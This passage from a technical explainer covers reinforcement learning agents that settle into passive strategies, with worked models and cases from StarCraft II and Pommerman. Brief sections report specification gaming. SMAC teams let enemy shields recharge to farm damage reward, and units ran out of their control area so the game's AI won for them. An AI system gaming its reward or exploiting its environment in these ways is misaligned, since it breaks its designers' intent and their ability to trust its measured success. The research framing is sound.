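where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. As the textbook section *13.7 On-Policy Learning* notes, the resulting values depend on the current exploration policy. Q-learning is off-policy: its update uses the highest estimate in the next position, whichever action the agent goes on to take. SARSA therefore judges an attack by the clumsy player who will carry it out, and Q-learning judges it by the best follow-up known so far. PPO and A3C are on-policy in this respect, like SARSA.

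Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates the difference with an agent that has to cross a grid from one bottom corner to the other, with a cliff along the edge between them. Each move earns a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff earns −100 and returns the agent to the start. With epsilon fixed at 0.1, Q-learning learns the shortest route, which runs beside the cliff, and SARSA learns a longer one through the upper part of the grid. On the short route, the agent passes through ten squares where it has a 2.5 per cent chance of randomly stepping off the cliff, so it falls on more than one crossing in five. SARSA therefore collects more reward during training, although Q-learning has found the better route for an agent that makes no random moves.

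SARSA's detour is correct for an agent that sometimes moves at random. If the designer gradually lowers epsilon to zero while training continues, both methods end up with the short route. But if the designer trains with epsilon at 0.1 and then switches exploration off, the SARSA agent keeps taking the detour, which it learned as protection against random moves it no longer makes.

The hold-or-attack model has a similar threshold. An agent that knows all three follow-up moves still plays each one correctly only 1 − 0.8ε of the time, because four out of five random choices are wrong. This probability falls to the break-even level of 0.79 when ε is about 0.26. Above that ε, SARSA rates holding higher than attacking even if the agent knows every move. Below it, attacking is worth more, but an agent that still rates holding higher attacks in at most 13 per cent of its games, so it has few chances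 to correct its estimate. An on-policy agent therefore needs high exploration to practise the follow-up moves, then low exploration to learn their value, and then enough further attacks to correct its estimate.

### Why a table escapes more easily than a network

The earlier tabular Q-learning agent, whose estimates all start at zero, now gets no shaped reward. When an attack fails, only the estimate for the wrong follow-up move drops to −1. The estimate for attacking stays at 0 because the highest-rated follow-up move is still at 0. But if a draw scores 0.1, the agent prefers holding, and with epsilon at 0.1 it attacks in one game in 20.

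Those few attacks are enough because, apart from random slips, the agent makes each of the twelve wrong follow-up moves only once. Four wins then carry the value of winning back to the first choice, one move at a time. The agent therefore needs at most 16 attacks, or about 320 games. An agent that never improved its follow-up moves would wait 2,500 games on average for its first win. With ten follow-up moves instead of three, that wait would grow to nearly 200 million games, while the tabular agent would need about 1,000.

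In principle, then, any epsilon that stays above zero lets tabular Q-learning escape. Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025), in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, prove the corresponding result for two-player zero-sum games in which one player moves at a time. If the game is deterministic and certain to end, and every action in every position continues to be tried during training, the estimates reach their correct values after a finite number of updates. But trying every action often enough can take a very long time. If epsilon is 1 divided by the number of games played, the agent never stops attacking, but it makes only about seven attacks in the first million games.

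A neural network weakens the argument further because it doesn't store its estimates separately. Four of the five follow-up moves in each position lose, and training on those losses can also lower the network's estimate for the fifth. If that happens, the highest estimate among the follow-up moves falls, and Q-learning lowers its estimate of the attack much as SARSA does. Wins are also scarce in the training data. Deep Q-learning usually draws random samples from a replay buffer, a store of recent moves. In the model, with epsilon at 0.1 and random follow-up moves, a buffer of 10,000 moves contains about four winning games. If each game lasted 100 moves, the buffer would hold 100 games and contain no win 96% of the time.

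Iradukunda and colleagues also compared tabular agents with deep Q-networks on the same radio task, using the same exploration schedule. The tabular agents reached an average throughput of 3.10, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between runs. The deep Q-networks' average of 2.72 was not significantly different, but their standard deviation was 0.94, and individual runs ranged from 0.62 to 3.70. The guarantee that holds for a table therefore doesn't reliably predict how a single training run of a network will turn out.

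Stopping exploration early causes another problem when there is an opponent. Anderson and colleagues point out that the final estimates may be consistent only for the positions that the trained policies reach. For an agent acting alone, these estimates still give the correct return of its own policy, even if a better policy exists. But a new opponent can steer the game into positions that training never covered, where the agent may do much worse than estimated. An agent that has settled on hiding can therefore have a high estimate for a hiding place that a different opponent would easily enter.

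One remedy is to explore with chosen opponents. During training, the agent's current policy alternates between playing itself and playing each opponent in a fixed set. Training stops when the games no longer bring up new positions or change the agent's score estimates. A test in Atlatl, a war game on a hexagonal grid, used a scenario with about a billion positions and 16 hand-written opponents. When trained without those opponents, the agent for the red side scored below its own estimates against some of them. When they were included, training finished after about 500,000 games, and both sides did at least as well as their estimates against all 16.

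The protected policies tended to be more conservative in longer runs. Anderson and colleagues attribute this partly to exploration concentrating on those opponents instead of the game in general. Opponents chosen for the threats they pose can reveal holes in an agent's defence without giving it much practice at winning. An agent that has stopped attacking would need opponents weak enough for a clumsy attack to succeed.

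### The hot stove effect

Earlier research describes the same bias in people and organisations. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Learners return to options that went well and avoid those that went badly, so they get the experience that would correct an overestimate but not an underestimate. This biases them against risky and unfamiliar options.

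Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias arises even when learners sample a bad-looking option less often rather than avoiding it altogether. In one example, an option pays 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Each learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two results average above zero and once more otherwise. The learner then estimates the option's value as the average of all its results. Across learners, these estimates average −0.141, and 58.7 per cent are negative.

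Bad early results carry more weight in the final estimate than good ones because fewer further results follow them. With a true average payoff of 0, if the first two results average +1 and ten more follow, the expected final estimate is 1/6. If the first two average −1 and only one more follows, it is −2/3. This downward bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the payoffs, so in a contest it affects the estimate for attacking, which can end in a win or a loss, but not the estimate for holding, which always earns the same. Denrell proves that the bias also affects learners who move their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result, as Q-learning with a constant step size does. The bias disappears as the number of samples grows, but this helps little if the agent has almost stopped sampling.

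In Denrell's example, the option's true value never changes, and the learner underrates it only through bad luck. In the hold-or-attack model, the agent can underrate attacking without bad luck, because its first estimate can be right for its skill at the time and then become too low as its follow-up moves improve. An agent that learns those moves without attacking, for instance from demonstrations, may keep avoiding attacks because its estimate predates the skill.

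Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias, because the learner is less quick to abandon an option after a bad start. But the learner also stays longer with options that really are bad. Designers face the same trade-off when they choose a smaller step size or a higher floor for epsilon.

### Making untried actions look better

Since experience corrects estimates that are too high more reliably than those that are too low, a designer can try to make the agent overrate everything it has not yet tried. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, do this by subtracting a constant from every reward, a method known as reward shifting. If the designer adds b to each reward in a task that never ends, the correct value of every action changes by

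b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ).

Adding a constant b = −0.01 to every reward, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, lowers every correct value by 1. A new network's estimates still start near zero, so it overestimates untried actions by 1 more than before. Training lowers the estimates for the actions the agent takes, which makes the untried ones look better by comparison. Adding a positive constant has the opposite effect, so the agent tends to keep choosing actions it has already tried.

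Sun and colleagues tested the method on single-agent tasks. In a maze where only the goal gave a reward, a negative shift helped Q-learning find the goal sooner than epsilon-greedy exploration or a bonus for rarely visited positions. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward also improved a deep Q-network across four small grid worlds and a task in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley. A popular novelty bonus made the same network worse. The bonus is positive everywhere at first, and an agent can collect it only by trying an action, so it acts like an upward shift and makes untried actions look worse. The bonus helped once the researchers shifted it below zero.

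Subtracting a constant at every step shifts the value of every action equally only if the agent's choices do not affect how long the episode lasts. In most contests they do, so the subtraction acts as a time penalty and can make a quick defeat score higher than a long draw. The designer can avoid this by applying the whole shift once per game. Without discounting, this can be done by subtracting 1 from the final result, so that a win scores 0, a draw −1 and a loss −2. Every policy's return falls by exactly 1, and a draw is still halfway between a loss and a win. With discounting, the designer can add b on every step except the last and b/(1 − γ) on the last, which gives the same discounted total for a game of any length. This is potential-based shaping with an equal potential in every position.

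In the hold-or-attack model, this change is enough to make a tabular Q-learning agent stop holding, even with epsilon at zero. The first time the agent holds, its estimate for holding falls to −1, below its estimate for attacking. It then keeps attacking until it wins, as it did with the potential of 0.5. The change helps a policy-gradient agent much less, because that agent's baseline soon falls by the same constant and cancels the shift.

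Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, compared several of these remedies on agents that had become stuck on one safe action. The task has no opponent. The agent repeatedly chooses the population size of a genetic algorithm, which searches for a hidden string of bits by improving a set of candidate solutions. Each candidate evaluated lowers the agent's reward, so the smallest population brings the smallest penalty at every step. The agents chose it almost everywhere, even though larger populations finish the search with fewer evaluations overall.

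For strings of 100 bits, constant epsilons from 0.2 to 0.5 barely helped a deep Q-network. With the original reward, no more than a tenth of the policies it passed through came close to a good reference policy. Entropy coefficients from 0.05 to 1 stopped PPO from settling early, but it had still not converged on a good policy after 2 million steps. Subtracting 3 from every reward worked much better for the deep Q-network. Its best policies then needed 5.42 evaluations per bit, compared with 5.31 for the best known policy. They needed 6.44 without a shift and 6.81 when the researchers added 3 instead.

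Better exploration may not explain all of that gain. The number of steps in this task depends on the agent's choices, so a negative shift also rewards finishing in fewer steps. Removing the discount, without any shift, lowered the figure from 6.44 to 5.50. The agents therefore favored the safe action partly because they gave so little weight to later rewards.

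## StarCraft II: buildings lifted out of reach, and the price of lost units

In StarCraft II, each player gathers minerals and gas, builds a base and an army, and wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, and a game lasts from a few minutes to an hour. A successful attack therefore depends on far more decisions than the three follow-up moves in the hold-or-attack model. In 2017 DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, released software for training agents on the game. They also reported results for some standard learning methods, but none of the agents learned to win the full game.

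### The tie at 30 minutes

Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) trained *StarCraft II* agents with A3C against the easiest of the game's ten built-in opponents. Both sides played Terran, one of the game's three races, on a single map. One set of runs rewarded only the final result, with +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. A game that reached 30 minutes counted as a tie. The researchers ran each of three network designs 100 times, choosing the learning rate and other settings at random. Each run lasted 600 million steps. The agents acted about three times a second, so a run contained more than 100,000 games even if every game went to the time limit.

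No agent won any of them. The most successful one avoided constant defeat by using the Terran race's ability to fly its buildings, moving them out of attack range. The built-in opponent then had trouble destroying every building within 30 minutes.

Flying away raised the agent's result from −1 towards 0, and it took only a few orders to select a building, lift it and move it. Getting from 0 to +1 meant building an economy and an army, finding the enemy and destroying every building, over thousands of steps with about 100 million possible actions at each. Agents struggled to learn even the early steps. Vinyals and colleagues also set a practice task that rewarded agents for producing marines, the basic infantry, and allowed only the actions needed to do so. The best A3C agent averaged 6 points, while a novice human player averaged 138.

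The training settings made it even harder to learn from a distant win. The entropy coefficient was 0.001, a tenth of the lowest value in the earlier table of attack rates. Each update counted the actual rewards of only the next 40 steps, about 14 seconds of play, and relied on the network's value estimate for everything after that. If the network has never won a game, it has no basis for learning that a barracks is worth building.

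The tie came from the time limit that the researchers had added. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (Opanowicz, 2021) explains that under the game's own rules, a draw occurs only when neither player has built or destroyed anything or collected resources for about six minutes. An opponent that is still mining prevents this, so without the time limit, the flying buildings would have delayed defeat but not produced a quick tie. Scoring the time limit as a loss would have removed the incentive to fly away, but agents that never win would then have received −1 in every game.

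A player can also run out of time in a game it has nearly won, because a single undiscovered enemy building prevents victory. *Compiled Agency* (2026) studies coding agents, which are language models that write and test programs, as they develop StarCraft II players. One agent's player took 46,824 of the 48,000 allowed game steps to win. In response, the agent added a systematic search of the whole map by several squads in parallel, and the player won the retest in 67 per cent fewer steps.

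The agent that flew its buildings away was stuck, because better policies existed under the same reward. According to Opanowicz, the easiest built-in opponent avoids building large armies, and people with little experience of the game can beat it. A year after the baselines, *TStarBots* (2018) reported a program with hand-written controllers that consistently beat every built-in level on the same map, though it played a different race. Flying away was also a poor defence, because a stronger opponent can build aircraft and shoot the buildings down. A search for the best response would have found this weakness quickly.

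### When the score replaced the result

Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents on Blizzard's running score, using the change in score at each step as the reward. The score adds up a player's unspent resources, completed upgrades, and units and buildings, whether finished or under construction. Mining raises it and losing units or buildings lowers it. Spending leaves it unchanged, because a worker that costs 50 minerals adds 50 points. Most agents kept their original workers mining and built nothing.

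Without discounting, this reward has the form of potential-based shaping, with the score as the potential. But the invariance theorem doesn't apply, because the researchers replaced the reward for winning with this one instead of adding the two together. The agent earns nothing for destroying enemy buildings or building an army, and it loses points when its units die. A quick victory would also end the game and the agent's mining income, so refusing to attack was reasonable under this reward.

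Building nothing did not maximize the score, since extra workers would have mined more. Another practice task rewarded agents for the resources they collected in a fixed time. The best agent averaged 3,978 points, against 6,880 for the novice human, and only the best of the convolutional agents learned to add workers. A likely reason is that most random orders to a worker interrupt its mining at once, while a new worker takes time to mine as much as it cost. The agents trained on the score therefore had the wrong reward for winning, and they were also stuck well below the score they could have reached.

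The same networks and learning method learned to fight when the battle could begin almost immediately. In a task that set nine marines against four roaches, a type of ground unit, agents earned 10 points for each roach killed and lost 1 for each marine killed. The best agent averaged about 100 points, compared with 41 for the novice and 215 for a professional. This suggests that the long preparation before the first battle was a bigger obstacle in the full game than combat itself.

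### How AlphaStar got past it

AlphaStar, DeepMind's later StarCraft II agent, reached Grandmaster level, the highest human league, with all three races in 2019. Its reward was still +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but it was no longer discounted. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) instead changed where learning started, how far the policy could drift and which opponents it met.

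The agent first learned to predict human actions from 971,000 recorded games, all by players in the top 22 per cent. The resulting policy won 87 per cent of games against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat. Further training on games won by the best players raised that to 96 per cent. Reinforcement learning then started from this policy, with a penalty for drifting away from it. In some games, the agent also received extra reward for following the order of construction from a human game.

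Vinyals and colleagues tested what each of these uses of human data contributed, in a reduced setup with one map and one race. They measured playing strength in Elo ratings, with zero set as the rating of a player that never acts.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Never acts | 0 |
| AlphaStar without human data | 149 |
| Easiest built-in opponent | 418 |
| Strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat | 603 |
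| Imitation of humans only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the human-trained policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with human construction orders as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar was rated 269 Elo points below the opponent that the 2017 agents had failed to beat, which implies a score of about 18 per cent against it. This was even though AlphaStar had a better network than the 2017 agents, practised against versions of itself and trained for up to 10 billion steps, about 17 times as many. The rating does not show whether AlphaStar was hiding or just playing badly, but the comparison is strong evidence that the 2017 agents failed because of poor exploration.

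The gain from starting with human play was smaller than the hold-or-attack model would suggest. In that model, an agent that begins with good follow-up moves goes on to learn the attack. In StarCraft II, reinforcement learning from the human-trained policy added only 84 points to imitation, and penalizing departures from that policy added another 380. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post published with the paper, offers an explanation. Some strategies are easier to improve than others, so the agent concentrates on those. The strategies it neglects then look less and less effective, and it abandons them. The same loop stops an agent from attacking, and starting with good play does not prevent the loop if training can later discard what the agent knew.

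The second part of the remedy was a league of opponents. AlphaStar's main agents played against themselves and frozen past versions, and they played more games against the versions that beat them most often. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. In the reduced setup, adding exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

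An exploiter that lost nearly every game would have had the same difficulty as a beginner facing an expert. So when its chance of beating the current main agents fell below 20 per cent, it played half its games against their earlier versions. The league picked each of these opponents with a probability proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the exploiter's chance of winning. This value is highest for evenly matched opponents. Schaul and colleagues found the same factor in their learning gradients, so the rule favours the opponents from whom an agent should learn fastest.

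The league's main purpose was to stop the agents from cycling through the same strategies and forgetting how to beat old opponents. It probably contributed less than the human data to solving the 2017 problem. DeepMind's post says that even with a strong league, the agents would have had almost no chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge.

### Small battles with a price on lost units

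Researchers can avoid the long preparation by starting the agents in a battle. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) does this with 14 scenarios that have no bases or mining. A separate agent controls each friendly unit and sees only what is near that unit. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy units, which attack at the start. The benchmark also stops friendly units from returning fire automatically, so they fight only when their agents order an attack.

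A battle ends when one side has no units left or when time runs out. Running out of time counts as a defeat, so a team cannot earn a tie by fleeing. Retreating can still be the right tactic. In one scenario, three ranged units face five melee units and can win only by backing away while they shoot. A tester therefore has to look at results as well as movements before calling a team passive.

The default reward function rewards damage to enemies and kills, with a bonus for winning. Because it doesn't penalize losing units, a team earns more by landing even one shot than by fleeing, which makes fighting attractive even to a team that nearly always loses. Enemies from the Protoss race have shields that recharge, and Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that some teams let these enemies recover instead of finishing them off, then damaged them again for more reward. These teams collected reward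 by fighting, without having to win.

An optional setting adds a price for the team's own losses. Writing p for that price and v for the value of a kill, the combat reward is

r = (damage to enemy) + v(enemy deaths) − p[(damage to own units) + v(own deaths)].

Suppose two equal armies are each worth 1, and ignore the bonus for winning. A team that destroys a fraction f of the enemy before losing all its units scores f − p, where p is the penalty for losing the whole army. A team that escapes unhurt until time runs out scores 0. At p = 0.5, a losing fight scores higher than escape if the team destroys more than half the enemy. At p = 1, every lost battle scores lower than escape, so a team that is still learning scores highest by staying out of range.

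Winning, however, earns more reward than escape at both values of p. The winner destroys the whole enemy army, worth 1, and loses less than its own whole army, so its total is positive even at p = 1. A team that could learn to win but avoids fighting at p = 1 is therefore stuck with a worse policy. With p well above 1, a victory with heavy losses could earn less than escape, and caution might then be the best policy.

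### Waiting for the others to attack

A price on losses has a further effect when several units have to attack together. Take two units facing an enemy that they can beat only as a pair. The team earns 1 if both attack, −p if only one does, and 0 if both stay back:

| | Unit 2 attacks | Unit 2 stays back |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit 1 attacks** | 1 | −p |
| **Unit 1 stays back** | −p | 0 |

The best outcome is for both to attack. But if both are staying back, neither can improve the result by attacking alone, so the team is at a local optimum. Whether learning leads there depends on how often each unit's partner attacks. If that probability is x, the average rewards for unit 1 are

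attack: x − (1 − x)p,

stay back: −xp.

Attacking has the lower average when x is below one half and p > x/(1 − 2x). If the partner attacks at least half the time, attacking is the better choice however large p is. The first case is an example of relative overgeneralisation, in which an agent rates its part of the best joint action below some other action because it averages over what its teammates currently do. In the hold-or-attack model, an attack fails because of the agent's own mistakes, but here a unit can do everything right and still learn that attacking is bad because its partner stayed behind.

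Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) derived this condition in *UneVEn* for a game in which two hunters must catch their prey together. Each hunter can catch, move left or move right, so x, the chance that a hunter tries to catch, is one third when both choose at random. Catching then looks worse than moving if the penalty p exceeds 1. Once the hunters start to prefer moving, x falls, and a smaller penalty is enough to make catching look worse. Reducing exploration by lowering epsilon then reinforces the mistake. If epsilon reaches 0.05 while both hunters rate moving best, each tries to catch only one time in 60, and any penalty above about 0.017 keeps them from learning to catch. At p = 0.5, a team could therefore learn to catch if it formed its preferences under random play, but not if it already avoided catching before epsilon fell.

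The problem gets worse when more units must attack together. Suppose the team earns 1 if all n units attack and loses p if only some do, and each unit attacks one third of the time. The same calculation gives a critical penalty of 1/(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1), which is 1 for two units, 1/3 for three and 1/127 for eight. Real battles are more forgiving, since part of the team can still do damage, but the trend explains why a penalty that seems small beside the reward can stop a group from ever attacking together.

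How a team estimates value also matters. VDN, a common method, learns a value for each action a unit can take, then adds up the values of the units' chosen actions to estimate the team's return. QMIX combines these values more flexibly, but an increase in one can never lower the total. Both methods let each unit choose its own best action without consulting the others, but neither can represent an attack that is good if a partner joins in and bad otherwise.

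### Exploring as if losses were cheap

UneVEn, a method proposed by Gupta and colleagues, leaves the penalty for losses unchanged in the target task. During training, the team also learns several related tasks with slightly different rewards, including some that penalize failure less. It can learn to coordinate in these easier tasks first. Early in training, the team often chooses actions according to the easier tasks' rewards, then gradually returns to using only the real reward. While it acts on the easier tasks, units attack together more often, which raises x and makes attacking look better in the real task too.

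The clearest test was a hunting game on a grid, with eight hunters and three prey. At least three hunters had to try to catch a prey at the same time. A catch earned a reward of 1, and an attempt by only one or two hunters incurred a penalty of p. With no penalty, VDN and QMIX both learned the task. Both failed once p reached 0.008, which is less than a hundredth of the reward for a catch. So did MAVEN, QTRAN, WQMIX and QPLEX, four methods designed to overcome the limits of VDN or QMIX. UneVEn learned the task at every penalty tested, up to 0.016.

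Gupta and colleagues also ran a version of UneVEn that learned the related tasks but always chose its actions for the real task. It failed at the two highest penalties for lost units, 0.012 and 0.016. Since only the choice of actions differed, this is good evidence that the easier tasks helped by changing what the team tried. Some of the rival methods can in principle represent the value of a joint attack correctly, but they still failed because epsilon-greedy exploration seldom produced enough joint attacks for them to learn it.

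The StarCraft experiments used the benchmark's reward with a penalty, p, for a team's own losses. At p = 0.5, VDN and QMIX won almost 100 per cent of their test battles on the maps in the comparison, and UneVEn matched them after learning slightly more slowly. On most maps, VDN and QMIX did about equally well with the default reward, with p = 0 and with p = 0.5. On some maps, the reward with a penalty worked better than the default, so a moderate penalty for losses need not make a team passive.

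Raising p to 1.0 doubled the weight on the team's own losses but left the enemy and the winning tactics unchanged. At this setting, VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, WQMIX and QPLEX all failed on many of the maps, including 8m, a battle between two groups of eight marines that the benchmark's designers had classed as easy. UneVEn outperformed them on every map tested, especially when it chose at each step the task with the highest predicted return.

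Win rates alone do not show how the failing teams lost. They may have fled, hesitated or attacked a few at a time. Gupta and colleagues infer relative overgeneralisation from the similarity to the hunting game. The reward also suggests a simpler reason for trouble at 1.0, since even a single agent commanding all the units would earn less reward from any lost battle than from escaping. The two explanations are compatible, and better exploration would help with both problems.

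A designer could also simply lower the penalty for lost units, but that would change what the team learns to value. Gupta and colleagues note that a cautious general may want a policy that protects their units. UneVEn keeps that preference, but it makes the learning problem larger and requires the designer to know which separate quantities make up the reward. In these battles the designer knows them, because they are damage and deaths on each side.

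### Winning by running away

Some agents in the same benchmark ran from the enemy for a different reason. Jakob Foerster, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that in early experiments without shaped reward, the teams' results improved steadily and training seemed to be working. When the researchers watched the battles, they found that the units had learned to run out of the area where the agents controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over the units and fought competently.

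These teams were winning, so their return was high. A tester who counted attack orders might still have mistaken their policy for a loss-limiting one, since the agents gave few such orders and moved away from the fight. Because the reward was for victory, which the teams achieved, Dharna and colleagues class the case as exploiting a weakness in the environment. They separate it from cases such as the recharging shields, where the reward was a poor measure of success.

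A smaller penalty for lost units would not have helped, nor would more exploration, which might have led the agents to the boundary sooner. Samvelyan and colleagues instead changed what happened at the boundary, so that the built-in AI no longer took control and the agents had to do the fighting themselves.

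## Pommerman: agents that stop placing bombs

Pommerman is a research version of the 1983 video game Bomberman. Four players start walled into the corners of an 11 by 11 board. Each turn, a player chooses one of six actions: stay put, move up, down, left or right, or lay a bomb. A bomb explodes ten turns later, and its flames kill any player they reach, including the one who laid it. At first the flames reach only the squares next to the bomb. They also destroy wooden walls, half of which hide a power-up: an extra bomb, longer flames or the ability to kick bombs across the board. Players can attack each other and get out of their starting corners only by using bombs.

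In the free-for-all version, the last player alive wins. In the team version, players who start in opposite corners are partners, and each sees only the squares around them. A team wins by outliving both opponents. A game that reaches 800 steps is a draw.

Agents trained to play Pommerman often stop placing bombs. *Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge et al., 2018), the paper that introduced the game, describes this as a local optimum in which the agent avoids blowing itself up by never using bombs, even though it needs them to win. Neither a deep Q-network nor PPO learned to play well against SimpleAgent, the game's hand-written agent, without very large batches of training data and shaped reward. In *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search as a Demonstrator within Asynchronous Deep RL* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor, 2018), deep Q-networks with and without memory learned only "coward" strategies that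 placed no bombs. *Backplay* (Resnick, Raileanu et al., 2018) tracked how often a PPO agent chose each action during training and found that the agent learned not to use bombs.

### How often a careless bomb is fatal

Gao and colleagues calculated how likely an agent is to kill itself if it lays a bomb and then moves at random. Their method counts paths. Let N(p, t) be the number of action sequences of length t that leave the agent on square p. With five actions (four moves and staying put) and no obstacles,

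N(p, t) = N(p, t − 1) + Σ N(q, t − 1),

where the sum runs over the four squares q next to p. At t = 0, N is 1 for the starting square and 0 elsewhere. After two steps there are 25 sequences. Five of them end on the starting square, two on each of the four squares beside it, two on each of the four diagonal squares, and one on each of the four squares two steps away in a straight line. Dividing by 5ᵗ turns these counts into probabilities.

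Walls change the count because a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was, so each blocked side of a square adds another N(p, t − 1). Bombs change it too, because an agent that steps off the bomb it has just laid cannot step back. If b sides of the bomb's square are blocked, (b + 1)ᵗ sequences keep the agent on the bomb for t steps. The agent has nine steps to get away, and it dies if it is still on the bomb or within reach of the flames after that.

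In a typical starting corner, walls block two of the four sides. After nine random steps, the agent has a (3/5)⁹, or about 1 per cent, chance of still being on the bomb and an 18 per cent chance of being on each of the two neighbouring squares. Its chance of dying is therefore about 38 per cent. For the four players on one typical starting board, Gao and colleagues got 39, 38, 46 and 38 per cent. The risk is lowest, at 16 per cent, when the agent is in the middle of an empty board. In their worst case, a long corridor with a bomb whose flames reach ten squares, the agent survives in only one of the 5⁹ possible sequences, or about one in two million.

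An agent may have to lay several bombs just to reach an opponent. If each one kills it with probability x, the chance that it dies somewhere in a series of k bombs is

1 − (1 − x)ᵏ.

With x = 0.4 and k = 8, a number of bombs that Gao and colleagues regard as realistic, the formula gives 1 − 0.6⁸, or 98.3 per cent, so the agent survives one such series in 60. Even at the 16 per cent risk per bomb on an empty board, it would survive only one in four. The formula treats every bomb as equally dangerous, but the risk changes as the agent clears space and its flames get longer. The formula also leaves out the difficulty of hitting an opponent. In the hold-or-attack model, the series with x = 0.4 would be an attack with q = 0.6 and k = 8.

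The agent also learns about the danger of laying bombs much sooner than about the benefit. An agent that can lay only one bomb at a time needs at least 80 steps to set off eight. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Gao and colleagues used, a win 80 steps away is worth about 0.0002, while death ten steps after laying a bomb carries a penalty of 0.35.

### Opponents that kill themselves

Opponents also blow themselves up, which gives an agent wins it did nothing to earn. Kartal and colleagues call these wins false positives. They reward whatever the agent was doing at the time, such as camping in a corner or wandering about. When an agent loses to its own bomb, which the paper calls a false negative, the loss punishes it for practising with bombs, which it needs to learn to use.

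Suppose an agent in a free-for-all wins a fraction w of its games by avoiding danger until the others are dead. If it also places one bomb in its starting corner and then moves at random, it survives that bomb about 60 per cent of the time, so its win rate drops to roughly 0.6w. Training therefore leads the agent to place fewer bombs whenever w is above zero, even if a draw earns the same score as a death.

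This may explain why the PPO agent in *Backplay* stopped placing bombs even though it received +1 for winning and −1 for anything else, without discounting. The hold-or-attack model would not predict this, because in that model scoring a draw the same as a loss removes the local optimum of holding. The agent's three opponents were copies of a program that had won an earlier Pommerman competition. When four copies of that program play each other, each wins about 20 per cent of the games, so at least three players die in roughly four games in five. An agent that merely survived could therefore expect to win some games against these opponents.

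A motionless opponent never kills itself, so an agent can beat it only with a bomb. In *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2019) trained plain A3C against this kind of opponent on an 8 by 8 board, with draws scored at −1. The agent learned to win more than 44 per cent of its games. The table compares this run with two others that had no special protection against self-kills.

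| Training run | Board and opponents | Draw score | Discount factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, PPO | 11 by 11, motionless opponents | 0 | 0.9 | No wins |
| Resnick and colleagues, PPO | 11 by 11, three competition programs | −1 | 1 | Stopped using bombs |
| Kartal and colleagues, A3C | 8 by 8, one motionless opponent | −1 | 0.999 | Learned to win |

The runs differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, and the smaller board probably helped because the agent needed fewer bombs to reach its opponent. But the only successful run was the one in which a draw scored the same as a loss and the agent could not get a lucky win by staying alive. Discounting still gave that agent some reason to survive, since it reduced the penalty to −0.45 for a draw at step 800, compared with −0.99 for death at step 10.

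Some agents win regularly without bombs. Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) report in *Skynet* that training an agent to beat SimpleAgent without ever placing a bomb is not difficult. The agent moves to a square diagonally next to SimpleAgent and blocks its escape, so SimpleAgent gets stuck on its own bomb. The agent is trying to win, so this is not a loss-limiting policy. But it depends on a flaw in SimpleAgent and fails against other kinds of opponent.

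To show how much that flaw matters, Gao and colleagues created CautiousAgent, a version of SimpleAgent that places a bomb only when it is certain to kill. Their agent, Skynet, won about 70 per cent of its games against a team of SimpleAgents, but only about 10 per cent against a team of CautiousAgents. Many of the other games were draws. A high win rate against SimpleAgent is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to attack.

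Team play adds another misleading reward, because both partners get the same final result. If one player kills both opponents while the other camps in a corner, training reinforces the camping too. It can also reinforce self-destruction, when an agent kills one opponent and blows itself up, but its partner goes on to win.

### Removing the fatal actions

Action pruning keeps the agent from blowing itself up while it learns. Before each turn, Gao and colleagues' program works out where each possible action would put the agent, then searches for the shortest route from there to a square that no bomb threatens. If the agent could not complete that route before the bomb explodes, the program removes the action. It applies the same test to laying a bomb, so the agent can lay one only where it would still have a way out. The neural network then chooses among the remaining actions.

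The search is fast because it looks no more than about ten steps ahead. It assumes bombs and opponents stay where they are, and it treats squares outside the agent's view as walls. If the whole board is visible and nothing else moves, it never removes the best action. In a real game it can be wrong, for example when an opponent kicks a bomb towards the agent.

Gao and colleagues trained PPO against motionless opponents, with and without pruning. Without pruning, the agent's success rate never rose above zero in 5,000 iterations of 80 games each, played over five days. With pruning, PPO learned to win both the free-for-all and the team version.

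Both agents received shaped rewards, but these were not enough without pruning. The agents earned 0.5 for killing an opponent and 0.01 for each piece of wood destroyed or power-up collected, and lost 1 for dying. A bomb that destroys a single piece of wood therefore raises the expected reward only if it kills the agent less than about 1 per cent of the time. For an agent moving randomly in a starting corner, the risk is about 40 per cent. Pruning lowered this risk directly, before the agent had learned anything.

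The pruned agents then played SimpleAgent, which they had never met in training. In three trials of 100 free-for-all games against three SimpleAgents, they won 40 to 43 games per trial, drew 12 to 17 and lost 41 to 48. A player as strong as SimpleAgent would win about 25 at most. Agents that hid would probably have drawn more games and lost fewer. In team play, the pruned agents won 65 to 76 games out of 100. SimpleAgent's flaws may have contributed to these results, but the agents had learned against opponents that gave away no free wins, so they must have known how to use bombs.

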